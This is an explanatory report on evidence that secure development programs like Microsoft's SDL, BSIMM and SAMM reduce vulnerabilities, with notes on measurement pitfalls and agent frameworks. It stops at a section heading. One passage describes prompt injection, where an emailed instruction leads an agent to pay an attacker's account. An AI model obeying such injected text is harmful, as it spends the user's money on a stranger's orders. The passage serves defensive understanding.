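# What evidence shows that lifecycle security programs work, and what carries over to agent frameworks

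## What is a lifecycle security program, and what would show that it works?

A lifecycle security program is a set of security activities that an organisation requires at each stage of building and running software, from planning to fixes after release. Its purpose is to reduce the number of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break the software's security) and to limit the damage from those that remain. The best-known program is Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, which the company made mandatory in 2004. SAP, Cisco and the US standards agency NIST have also published programs.

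These programs replaced an older practice called "penetrate and patch," in which a company finished a product, let someone attack it, and then repaired whatever broke. According to Williams (2021), in *Secure Software Lifecycle*, a chapter of a reference work from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attackers could use a flaw for months before anyone noticed, hurried patches sometimes opened new holes, and many customers never installed the patches. By the early 2000s, attacks on Microsoft's web server had become so frequent that the research firm Gartner advised companies to stop using it. In January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority, and two weeks later Microsoft delayed a version of Windows for a security review. Microsoft later made this emergency work routine through the SDL.

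Governments have since begun to build on such programs. In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the US announced plans to make software companies liable for insecure products, with an exemption for those that follow a baseline standard of secure development (Poll, *Two decades of secure software development*). The exemption makes sense only if following the standard produces safer software.

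### The stages of the SDL

Lipner and Howard, two Microsoft security engineers, described the company's program in six stages in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). In the first stage, requirements, the product team contacts a central security team, which assigns it an adviser known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy". The adviser stays with the product until release and tells the team early on which security conditions the product must meet before it ships.

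During design, the team decides which components the rest of the software depends on for its security, which features to leave off by default, and the fewest privileges each part can run with. It also does threat modelling, a structured search of the design for possible attacks and ways to stop them. For each component, the team lists the assets the software manages and the interfaces that lead to them, estimates how likely harm to each asset is, and chooses countermeasures. In a payroll program, the salary table would be an asset, and the login page and the nightly backup would be interfaces that lead to it.

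In the implementation stage, developers write the code, following coding standards that help them avoid error-prone constructions, and reviewers read it for security flaws. Static analysis tools inspect the code automatically without running it, while fuzzing tools run the software on masses of generated inputs to make it fail. Developers use the threat models from the design stage to see which code needs the most care, and testers use them to decide which interfaces to fuzz first.

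Verification starts once the software has all its functions and outside users are trying a beta version. The team then holds a "security push", a concentrated round of further review and testing that also covers code from earlier versions. When Microsoft ran its first pushes in early 2002, the products involved happened to be at this stage. Lipner and Howard later concluded that the timing was good because reviewers see the finished version.

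The central security team conducts the Final Security Review two to six months before the software is complete. The product team fills in a questionnaire and is interviewed. The reviewers re-examine bugs that the team had dismissed as harmless to security, and they check whether flaws newly reported in similar software also affect this product. For a major version they add penetration testing, in which specialists attack the software as an outsider would. Lipner and Howard use the penetration test to measure readiness, not to find bugs. If it finds many, the earlier stages have failed, and the team should return to them instead of fixing only the bugs the test found.

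In the last stage, support, the company evaluates vulnerability reports and publishes advisories (notices describing a vulnerability) with updates. It then works out how each flaw got through, so it can change a tool or a training course to catch similar flaws. Annual security training for engineers runs alongside all six stages.

Microsoft has since rearranged the SDL several times, and Poll counts ten practices in the latest edition, but the content is still recognisable. It is no easier to tell which practices improve security, because they depend on one another. A threat model, for example, has no effect unless someone acts on it. Lipner and Howard also observe that bug counts understate the value of threat modelling, since much of that value comes from preventing flaws before anyone writes them.

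### What an agent framework does

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory and outside data so that it can act. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 open-source frameworks, with LangChain and AutoGen among the most prominent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and pay it. The framework puts this request in a prompt with the developer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request that the framework run a function, in this case a mailbox search. The framework runs the search and adds the resulting emails to the prompt. From this longer prompt, the model generates a call to a payment function, which the framework also runs. Once the model produces text with no tool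 call, the framework shows that text to the user as the answer. The model can act on the mailbox and the bank account only through functions that the framework runs.

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, if a stranger emails the user an order to pay a different account, that order ends up in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may pay the stranger. Designers of conventional software have a rule against this, which Williams repeats from a 2014 list by the IEEE Center for Secure Design: keep data and control instructions strictly separate, and never process control instructions from an untrusted source. A language model takes in data and instructions as a single stream of text, so developers can enforce the rule in the code around the model but not reliably inside it.

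Most of a framework is nevertheless ordinary code that parses text, calls functions and stores data. Wang and colleagues map agent development onto the usual lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance, and add that testers have to allow for an agent's autonomy and unpredictability. Evidence about conventional software may therefore carry over to much of a framework, but it is least likely to apply to the model.

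### What to count

To show that a program works, a researcher needs an outcome measure, meaning whatever the study counts as security. The most common choice is the number of reported vulnerabilities, often taken from the public catalogue of flaws with CVE identifiers. This count is easy to collect, but it leaves out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that the vendor found and fixed without telling anyone.

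Raw counts give a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one, and severity ratings correct for this. But ratings are judgements, and whoever makes them may have an interest in the result. Microsoft had no formal severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so Lipner and Howard compared that version with its successor using ratings that Microsoft assigned afterwards. Ratings may also be getting scarcer. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, reports in *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026) that NIST has sharply cut back the analysis it adds to CVE entries.

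Time to fix measures how well a company responds to flaws, but it is a poor guide to how many the company created. The measurement also usually ends when the vendor publishes the fix, which can be years before customers are protected. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. Williams cites a January 2017 scan that still found 200,000 unpatched devices on the internet.

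Exploitation, meaning actual use of a flaw by attackers, is closer to what people care about, but it is rare. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of 18 field studies, cites an estimate that attackers ever exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities. For flaws discovered by AI systems, the share so far is about 1%, according to research by the security company VulnCheck reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers choose targets worth the effort, so a badly written product with few users may have no recorded attacks. Attacks that nobody notices also go uncounted.

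Losses, such as insurance claims or the cost of a breach, are the most direct measure of harm but the furthest removed from the developer's work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) describes a study of companies that host websites for many customers, in which the number of addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained a further 3%. To detect a development program's effect on losses, a study would have to separate it from the effects of differences in size, configuration and patching among the organisations that use the software.

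Most studies still measure reported vulnerabilities. The number reported is the number of flaws present multiplied by the share that people find, and the main defect of this measure is that a program can change both. In an invented example, product A has 100 flaws and product B, built under a good program, has 60. Researchers find 20% of the flaws in A, but B's maker runs a busy reporting scheme and people find 50% of the flaws in B. B therefore has 30 reported vulnerabilities and A has 20, although B has fewer flaws.

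| | Flaws present | Share found | Flaws reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Product B | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Product A, searched harder | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Product B, searched equally hard | 60 | 80% | 48 |

In the first two rows, B looks 50% worse than A, although it has 40% fewer flaws. B will look worse whenever people find more than a third of its 60 flaws, because they found only 20 in A. The counts put the products in the right order in the last two rows, where the search is equally thorough for both. A product's count can also fall because researchers lose interest in it, and then any program its maker adopted that year appears to have worked.

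Since 2025, searching with AI has raised the share of flaws found, but unevenly. VulnCheck's *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reported that Chrome's CVE count rose 563% for the year to mid-May and Mozilla's rose 157%. Chrome is very unlikely to have become several times less safe in those months. Overall, CVE publications were 46% above forecast from January to April, and Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. SecurityBrief reported that Éireann Leverett, a lead member of the team behind the original forecast, also said the rise came from a changed ability to find flaws.

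The extra flaws that more searching finds can still do harm, however. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's. A comparison of vulnerability counts from before and after 2025 therefore reflects the new search tools at least as much as the program being evaluated.

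### Which studies deserve more trust

Study designs differ in how well they separate a program's effect from the effects of other changes. From weakest to strongest at this, they are vendor before-and-after counts, correlations across projects, matched comparisons and controlled experiments.

In a before-and-after count, a vendor compares a product built under its program with an earlier one built without it. Microsoft's early evidence for the SDL was of this kind, and Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to make conclusive claims from it. The code, customers, attackers and amount of searching all change between versions, along with the program. The vendor also picks which products to compare and has a reason to prefer a good result.

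Correlations across many organisations don't depend on examples chosen by a vendor, but they can be distorted by confounders, factors such as popularity that affect both the use of a practice and the outcome. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) examined open-source JavaScript and Python packages, using an automatic score for each package's security practices. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Popularity could explain this without good practices causing flaws, since a popular package is likely to attract both careful maintainers and more people looking for vulnerabilities. A confounder can also make a practice look more effective than it is. According to a study cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, organisations that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password,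 paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, against 81% for the others. A second login step does not help anyone restore encrypted files, so the likelier explanation is that organisations that adopt it are better prepared in general. Woods and Böhme conclude more broadly in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that simple statistical relationships produce spurious results about security measures.

A matched comparison pairs each project that uses a practice with one that does not but is similar in age, size, language and popularity, and follows both over the same period. This controls for measurable confounders, but not for others such as how much a team cared about security before adopting the practice.

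In a controlled experiment, researchers decide by chance who uses the practice, so that differences in care or skill even out across the groups. This is the best design for establishing cause, and it suits small questions, such as whether developers with a certain tool find more planted flaws in an afternoon. It doesn't suit whole programs, because no company is going to build an operating system twice, once with a program and once without. In *Empirical Evaluation of Secure Development Processes*, the report of a 2023 research seminar, Bodden, Weber and Williams acknowledge that whole processes for building secure software usually escape rigorous evaluation. Techniques exist for evaluating the coding and testing stages, because the link between what a tool does and what ends up in the product is fairly direct. They consider requirements, threat modelling and architecture just as important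 but much harder to test.

Controlled tests have limits too. To assess Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic security measures, researchers invented four companies and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random. The scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected the companies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives good reasons to expect less in practice. The exercise assumed that companies install patches promptly, which they often don't, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. An artificial test can show that a measure is able to work, but field studies, despite their confounders, are needed to find out whether it reduces harm to real organisations under real attack.

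### Twenty-eight methodologies and one full case study

*Secure Software Development Methodologies* (Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya, 2022) reviews 28 programs published between 2004 and 2022, of which 14 came from industry, six from government bodies and eight from academic researchers. For each program, it examines what evidence its creators had given that it works.

The reviewers found no evidence that the industry and government programs were effective. NIST argues that the practices in its framework can reduce vulnerabilities but offers no experiment or data in support. SAP compared its program with NIST's and found that nearly every recommendation had a counterpart, which shows only that the two documents agree. The reviewers' conclusion is slightly harsh on Microsoft, whose engineers did publish vulnerability counts, though the reviewers treat these as the company's own assertion. They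 also searched only documents that were freely available or within their academic subscriptions, so companies may hold better unreleased data.

The academic programs did little better. Four of the eight came with no evidence. One team illustrated its method on a messaging application but didn't evaluate the result, and two others tried theirs only on the requirements and design stages. The only full case study appears to show a large improvement, from 129 security breaches in about three years before the program to none in the year after.

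Those numbers are weak evidence. The original paper, *Towards Building Secure Software Systems* (Sodiya, Onashoga and Ajayi, 2006), covers one organisation in Nigeria whose staff shared an accounting package. Some of them misused their access to alter the salary table, stop loans and cancel purchase records. Six employees and three outside consultants built a replacement, following the paper's program of security training, threat modelling, a written security specification, design review and penetration testing. The paper records no breaches for about a year after the switch.

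The old package averaged some 43 breaches a year, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop to zero. But the organisation replaced the whole system, and any new package with tighter access rights might have stopped the same employees, whether or not its builders had followed a security program. There was no comparison organisation. The staff may well have known that the new system was a response to their behaviour, which would give them a reason to behave better for a while. The zero also depends on the monitoring, which the researchers did themselves without explaining how anyone detected a breach in either period. More than half of the original 129 were breaches of confidentiality, such as reading records without permission, which can easily go unnoticed.

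Even if the program caused the whole improvement, the case concerns insiders abusing privileges on an internal network, so it has little bearing on whether a program reduces the flaws that outside attackers find in software with millions of users. Sodiya and colleagues end their paper by asking for more testing of their model. Sixteen years later, theirs was still the only full case study in the review.

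## Did vulnerabilities fall at companies that adopted a program?

Microsoft has published several comparisons of products built before and after the SDL, and each shows a drop in reported vulnerabilities. In Windows, the drop was between 20% and 61%, depending on which versions Microsoft compared and what it counted. Hardly any other company has published counts from before and after it adopted a program, so most of what is known about whole programs comes from Microsoft. Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya found no evidence of effectiveness for the industry programs they reviewed.

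### Windows Server 2003, SQL Server and Exchange

The first figures were for server software. Microsoft announced flaws in "security bulletins", each of which could cover several flaws. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gave totals of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000, which Microsoft built before the SDL, and 24 for its successor, Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard counted only bulletins rated critical or important, the top two of Microsoft's four severity grades, in the year after each release. In a 2005 Microsoft interview, Howard put the fall at 63% and described it as a fall in vulnerabilities, but he gave no totals. If that figure counts individual flaws, the improvement did not come from putting more flaws into each bulletin.

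Windows Server 2003 is a weak test of the SDL because its developers applied only part of it. They held a security push late in development, in 2002, and went through the first Final Security Review, but Microsoft did not make the SDL mandatory until 2004. The first products to go through the complete process, including SQL Server 2005, came out in November 2005. The 61% fall is therefore better evidence for a concentrated effort that had the chief executive's attention than for a routine program. The number of bulletins for all Microsoft products was also falling before the SDL became formal policy, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing updates monthly, which makes it easier to combine related fixes in one bulletin.

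The SQL Server database and Exchange mail server teams also ran security pushes, with threat modelling, code review and security testing. Each shipped the results in a service pack, a release that collects many fixes. Lipner and Howard compared equal periods before and after the service pack, 24 months for SQL Server 2000 and 18 months for Exchange 2000, and reported fewer security bulletins afterwards. This comparison is better than the Windows one because the product and most of its code stayed the same, but it still doesn't control for how hard people searched for vulnerabilities. For SQL Server, the searching probably didn't decrease at first, because the SQL Slammer worm hit thousands of SQL Servers in 2003 and made the product an obvious target.

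*SQL Server Security Vulnerabilities* (Webb, 2008) reports findings by Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, that SQL Server 2000 had had no security bulletin since January 2004 and SQL Server 2005 had never had one. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) quotes David Litchfield, a researcher at NGS Software who had compared SQL Server with Oracle's database. He credited the SDL for SQL Server's low vulnerability count because Microsoft fed the lessons of each flaw back into development, and he judged that Oracle was "making the same basic mistakes". However, he inferred Oracle's methods from its patches and had no inside knowledge of them.

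The period without reported flaws ended in 2008, when Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* listed a flaw in SQL Server components that let a user gain extra privileges. A 2009 bulletin covered a flaw in SQL Server 2000 that could let an attacker run code remotely. SQL Server 2000 was already an old product, so that flaw had probably survived the push and several years without reports. The lack of reported flaws in those years did not mean that the product had no serious ones.

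### Windows Vista and Windows XP

Vista, released to businesses in November 2006, was the first version of Windows to go through the whole SDL. Jones compared the number of vulnerabilities in Vista's first year with the number in the first year of Windows XP, which was released in October 2001. In a second report, he compared the 2007 vulnerabilities of Vista and XP Service Pack 2, the 2004 update that most XP users were running.

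| Comparison | What Microsoft counted | Older version | Newer version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first year | Critical and important bulletins | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| XP and Vista, first year | Flaws fixed | 65 | 36 | 45% |
| XP and Vista, first year | Flaws disclosed, fixed or not | 119 | 66 | 45% |
| XP and Vista, first year | Bulletins | 30 | 17 | 43% |
| XP and Vista, first year | Days on which updates came out | 26 | 9 | 65% |
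| XP Service Pack 2 and Vista, 2007 | Flaws fixed | 56 | 45 | 20% |
| XP Service Pack 2 and Vista, 2007 | Critical and important flaws fixed | 50 | 36 | 28% |

The first-year figures for Vista come from Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* and from Computerworld. Computerworld gave XP's total as 129, but the 65 fixed and 54 open flaws add up to 119.

The choice of baseline matters most here. XP came out before Gates's memo, and readers complained that Vista was being compared with a version nobody used any more. Jones's second report, described in Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count*, responded to that complaint, and the gap fell from 45% to 20%. Howard had claimed in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* that Vista was on track for about half as many vulnerabilities as XP Service Pack 2, but Jones's count does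 not support that.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the SDL. The 45% comes from comparing products released five years apart. The 20% comes from comparing Vista with a version that had already received a good deal of security work, so it may understate what Microsoft gained from 2002 onwards. I would trust the comparison within 2007 more, because both versions were exposed to the same researchers in the same year.

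### The rival explanations

Critics at the time offered several other reasons for Vista's lower numbers, including the bundling of multiple fixes into one patch. Eric Schultze of the patch management company Shavlik, quoted in Claburn's *Windows Vista Deemed 'Most Secure'* (2008), asked whether a single Internet Explorer patch that fixed five problems should count as one vulnerability or five. *What security push?*, a 2007 post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, similarly complained that monthly bundles hid how many flaws each set of patches fixed.

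Jones's figures allow a rough check of whether bundling explains Vista's lower count of flaws. In XP's first year, Microsoft fixed 65 flaws in 30 bulletins, or 2.2 each. In Vista's, it fixed 36 in 17, or 2.1 each. Bulletins did not cover more flaws than before, so bundling does not explain the lower count. Microsoft also heavily promoted a larger fall in patch days, from 26 to 9, but that mostly reflects a change of schedule, because XP's first year came before the monthly Patch Tuesday releases.

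Slow uptake was another possible explanation. Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee said in SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* that he knew of no businesses running Vista, so malware writers had no reason to attack it. Claburn reported a reply from Austin Wilson, a director in Microsoft's Windows group, who said that Microsoft had shipped 100 million copies and that researchers had been hunting for holes since the company handed out test copies at the 2006 Black Hat security conference. Shipped copies are not necessarily in use, but the point about researchers has some force. Jones counted reported flaws, and a researcher can build a reputation by breaking a new version of Windows before many people run it, so slow uptake explains a lack of attacks better than a lack of reports.

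Researchers may also have turned away from Microsoft altogether. Microsoft's Lipner told eWeek that the SDL "has driven security researchers to look elsewhere", and he expected them to turn to websites and other companies' applications. If he was right, reports fell partly because fewer people were looking, and the improvement was smaller than the counts suggest.

Microsoft shipped new defaults and protections together with the SDL, and they are the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the SDL's own effect. Gartner had once told companies to abandon Microsoft's web server, but the version in Windows Server 2003 had only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a flaw in a component that the standard installation leaves out. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard describes Microsoft switching off an old messaging service in XP Service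 Pack 2, then deleting it from Vista along with support for an ageing network protocol, which removed any flaws in that code without anyone having to find them.

Vista also had features that limited the damage from remaining flaws. User Account Control made it easier to work without administrator rights, and Wilson pointed out that 12 of Vista's first 23 bulletins listed a lower impact for people without those rights. Schultze answered that Wilson had left out the patches that were more critical on Vista than on XP. Microsoft's timeline of the SDL places two more protections in the same period, 2006 to 2008. Data Execution Prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running code stored in memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR) loads parts of a program at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker can't easily find them. Neither removes flaws, so they can explain fewer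 successful attacks but not fewer flaws.

Safer defaults are one of the SDL's stated principles, so a customer choosing between two versions of Windows can credit the program with them. But a company deciding which practices to copy cannot tell from the vulnerability totals whether threat modelling and code review helped, or whether turning features off would have been enough. In Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner credited both more secure code and a smaller attack surface (the amount of software exposed to attackers), but did not estimate how much each contributed.

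Infection figures pointed the other way. Visual Studio Magazine's *Vista Vulnerability Study Puts Microsoft on Defensive* (2008) reports that the software company PC Tools found malware on 639 of every 1,000 Vista machines, against 586 for Windows 2000. Wilson objected that PC Tools had no proper control, and cited Microsoft's own statistics from 450 million runs of its malware removal tool. The objection is fair, since the machines PC Tools could scan were hardly a random sample. Many infections also happen because a user installs something, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of Vista's code. Still, a lower vulnerability count need not mean fewer infected computers.

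Outside analysts mostly accepted that Vista was an improvement but rejected the vulnerability counts as proof. In 2008, Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Burton Group listed other possible reasons for the decline in public discoveries and started a public argument. Hulme, in *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics*, found some of those reasons dubious but agreed that Microsoft should provide better measures. Howard defended vulnerability counts as "the only concrete metric we have".

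### Testing old and new versions in the same way

Fuzzing tests provide a better measure for Microsoft Office. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky tested several versions and found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94%, according to results Lipner cites in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Because an outsider tested the versions in the same way, changes in researchers' interest cannot explain the difference. Will Dormann of the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University separately found a steep fall in Office's exploitable flaws, according to Linux Today's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Office and OpenOffice compared*.

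Kaminsky's tests are the strongest evidence in Microsoft's favour, but they are narrow. Microsoft's *Fuzz Testing in Office* describes how the company had itself fuzzed Office 2010, altering millions of files in more than 300 formats tens of millions of times a week. Kaminsky was therefore testing for the kind of flaw that Microsoft had worked hardest to remove. The tests show that heavy fuzzing leaves fewer flaws for other people's fuzzers to find, but they don't show a 94% fall in design flaws, which fuzzing rarely exposes. Linux Today also warned that automatic evaluations of this kind reveal little about the actual threat.

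Microsoft published its *SDL Progress Report* in March 2011 and describes it as covering progress in reducing vulnerabilities and developing protections from 2004 to 2010 (Microsoft, 2011). In *Microsoft SDL report card*, McGraw (2011), a software security specialist, praised the company's openness and wished that other software vendors would issue such reports. McGraw also noted that the press had mostly picked up the pages on how widely software used DEP and ASLR. Those figures measure adoption of two protections, which a vendor could adopt without a lifecycle program.

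A reader of the same mailing list replied that Microsoft's recent flaws seemed much the same as ever in number and type. Christey (2011), who worked on vulnerability data at the research organisation MITRE, attributed the raw numbers to the attention that Microsoft's market share attracted, but disagreed about the types. Christey said that simple buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, had given way to errors that were harder to detect and exploit. That shift is some evidence of better development, since a team that still made elementary mistakes would keep getting reports of them. However, it is based on one expert's judgment, and Christey gave no count of types by year.

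### OpenBSD, an independent test of auditing

Microsoft's figures come from the company that sold the products. Ozment and Schechter had no such stake in OpenBSD, the free operating system they studied in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Its developers had long put security first. They did not follow a lifecycle program in the sense used here, but they spent years searching old code for flaws, as Microsoft did for a few months in its security pushes. Ozment and Schechter asked whether such work reduces the rate at which people report flaws. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing fall in that rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris or FreeBSD.

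The researchers followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998 and ending in November 2005. They combined the project's own list of vulnerabilities with four public databases, then searched its history of source code changes to find when developers had introduced and fixed each flaw. These dates let them separate flaws already in version 2.3, which they called foundational, from flaws that later work had added. A simple count for each version would mix the two.

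Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were foundational. Fewer of these were discovered over time, with 55 in the first three and a half years and 32 in the next four, and Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence for the decline. But the median foundational flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began, even though the system's developers were looking for flaws throughout.

New OpenBSD code was not clearly better than old. Code from version 2.3 accounted for 62% of the reported flaws and at least 61% of the lines in the last version, so the old code had roughly its proportional share of flaws. The next release had 33 reported flaws per million lines of new or altered code, based on only 14 flaws, against 8.6 for version 2.3. Howard, by contrast, called age the best indicator of flaws in Microsoft's code. The findings may differ because OpenBSD's developers had thoroughly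 audited their old code before the study began, fixing many flaws without announcing them.

The main weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that they could not measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. In *BSD Kern Vulns*, the security researcher van Sprundel later questioned whether enough people were looking for flaws across the whole BSD family, given its low vulnerability counts. Ozment and Schechter also did not track a comparison system in the same way, and they sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as one flaw, which could exaggerate the decline.

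Their results also show that a first-year count can miss most of a product's flaws, since only 16 of the 87 foundational flaws came to light in the first year of the study. The same may be true of Vista's first-year count. Comparing two products' first-year counts is reliable only if researchers worked through both at about the same speed.

### Did the improvement last?

Microsoft's later record doesn't clearly show whether vulnerabilities fell. An editorial, ;login:'s *Musings* (2020), concluded that the 2002 push "didn't work" because administrators still had to install patches constantly, though it granted that the worms had slowed. Frequent patching is weak evidence of failure, since a vendor that finds and fixes more of its flaws also issues more patches. Yearly totals have the same problem. BeyondTrust, a security company that adds them up, counted 1,360 Microsoft vulnerabilities in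 2024, a record at the time. That total isn't comparable to the 45 bulletins of 2004, because it counts individual flaws across a much larger range of products, including cloud services. AI-assisted searching has increased counts elsewhere since 2025, which makes later totals even harder to interpret.

Lipner and Howard revisited this history in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2023) and drew lessons about creating secure software at scale. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software* (2019), Lipner had already credited the SDL's success to a security team that helped developers instead of measuring their compliance, and to developers who accepted that security mattered. Vulnerability counts can't test that explanation. If it is right, another company could copy every required activity and still miss the benefit, and Microsoft could lose the benefit while keeping the activities.

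In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge access to email accounts at 22 organisations, including the account of the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that the company had drifted from the priorities of Gates's 2002 memo. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) had been mandatory for almost twenty years by then. Much of the failure was outside the SDL's original scope, because it involved an old key that Microsoft should have retired and the monitoring of a running cloud service. A software flaw that made Microsoft's systems accept a consumer-account key for business accounts also contributed.

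Microsoft had begun its response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. In September 2024 the company said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it, and that it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, the separate areas that customers hold in its cloud. These figures describe the work done but don't compare flaws or intrusions before and after it, so they give outsiders less to check than the 2005 bulletin counts did.

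## Do projects with higher maturity scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

Microsoft's figures compare successive versions of one company's products. Another way to test lifecycle security programs is to score many organisations or projects against the same maturity model (a list of security activities) and see whether the high scorers have fewer vulnerabilities.

The results are mixed. The largest dataset on companies doesn't track vulnerabilities. Among open-source packages, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* found more reported vulnerabilities at higher scores, while later work from the same research group found fewer unfixed ones. Part of the later result probably comes from how the scoring tool calculates the score.

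### How BSIMM and SAMM score a program

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a catalogue of security activities that researchers have observed in real companies. They began collecting data in 2008, and by 2020 the list had 121 activities. To score a company, assessors hold about 20 interviews with its central security team and with people in development. They then decide which activities the company performs well enough to earn credit, calibrating their decisions against those for other companies. The company gets a scorecard comparing its activities with those of similar firms. This description comes from *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams. It is partly an insider's account because Migues helped create BSIMM and maintains its data.

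The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), published by the security nonprofit OWASP, sets out what companies should do, whereas BSIMM lists what they already do. SAMM divides software security into 15 practices, such as threat assessment and security testing, with three levels of maturity in each. A typical question is how many of its applications a team has threat modelled. The possible answers are none (0), some (0.25), at least half (0.5), and most or all (1), and they combine into a score from 0 to 3 for each practice.

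Both scores record what a team does, but not how well it works. A team that threat-models all its applications gets full marks for that question whether it finds ten serious flaws or none. Even a practice that seems sensible can be less effective than expected. Zahan (2025), in *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, gives the example of password rules. Organisations long required capital letters, numbers and symbols, until experiments showed that many users made predictable changes to passwords they already had. A company that enforced those rules would have scored well.

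A BSIMM score can also fall without any loss of security. Many companies have a "satellite", a group of developers with a special interest in security who help their colleagues with it. The share of companies with credit for finding new satellite members by observation fell from 22% in 2012 to under 1% in 2020. BSIMM's creators suggest that a company may no longer need to look for members once enough engineers volunteer.

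### What BSIMM companies adopted

Weir and colleagues analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies up to April 2020, covering about 675,000 developers. They focused on the 73 activities that the central security team is responsible for. The median company had six people on that team and 800 developers. In the assessments since 2015, they identified a "starter pack" of 11 activities that companies tend to do together and that at least 61% of companies did.

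| Starter-pack activity | Companies doing it |
|---|---|
| Identify where release gates belong and gather evidence for them | 88% |
| Identify legal duties to protect personal data | 86% |
| Create or work with an incident response team | 83% |
| Build and publish security features for developers to use | 80% |
| Combine the demands of different regulations | 72% |
| Publish the security process and update it | 68% |
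| Create a security portal | 68% |
| Create security standards | 67% |
| Create a security policy | 63% |
| Give awareness training | 61% |
| Have the security team review code when the opportunity arises | 61% |

Most of these activities produce rules and documents, and only the last involves reading a product's code. Although 88% of companies had identified where their security gates belonged, only 43% enforced the gates and tracked exceptions. The list leans towards paperwork partly because Weir and colleagues left out activities that developers and testers carry out themselves, so it understates how much testing these companies do.

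The analysis shows only which activities go together, so the order implied by "starter pack" is an inference. There is some direct evidence of change over time. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, the share of companies with a standards review board rose from 27% to 52%, and the share controlling the risk from open-source components rose from about 6% to 24%. The share using a list of the most common bugs to drive change fell from about 20% to 9%. Some of these changes may reflect who took part. The average number of activities dropped between 2012 and 2016, and Weir and colleagues think this may be because the early participants were the keenest.

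They recommend the starter pack to newcomers because the companies in the sample were pioneers, so "their approaches are likely to be good ones to follow". This is an argument from example, but pioneers can all make the same mistake, as they did with passwords, and companies adopt several of these activities because regulators require them. The dataset doesn't show whether companies with the starter pack had fewer vulnerabilities or breaches than those without it.

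The number of activities did rise with the number of security specialists. The combined size of the security team and satellite, on a logarithmic scale, explains about 48% of the variation in activities. Weir and colleagues give the figure as 69%, but 0.69 is the correlation, which has to be squared to get the share explained. Even 48% is a lot for one variable, so a BSIMM score largely measures how many security people a company employs.

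Surveys come a little closer to measuring outcomes. Zahan cites 2022 research by Google's DORA team, which studies software delivery, that linked software supply chain security practices with faster response and deployment. Respondents also expected fewer vulnerabilities, which is weaker evidence than a count. Morrison's Security Practices Evaluation Framework (2015) proposed measuring the relationship more directly by recording each project's security practices, its security outcomes, and context such as its size. Collecting this data by hand is slow, and the larger studies have relied on a tool that detects the practices automatically.

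### Scorecard and the packages with known vulnerabilities

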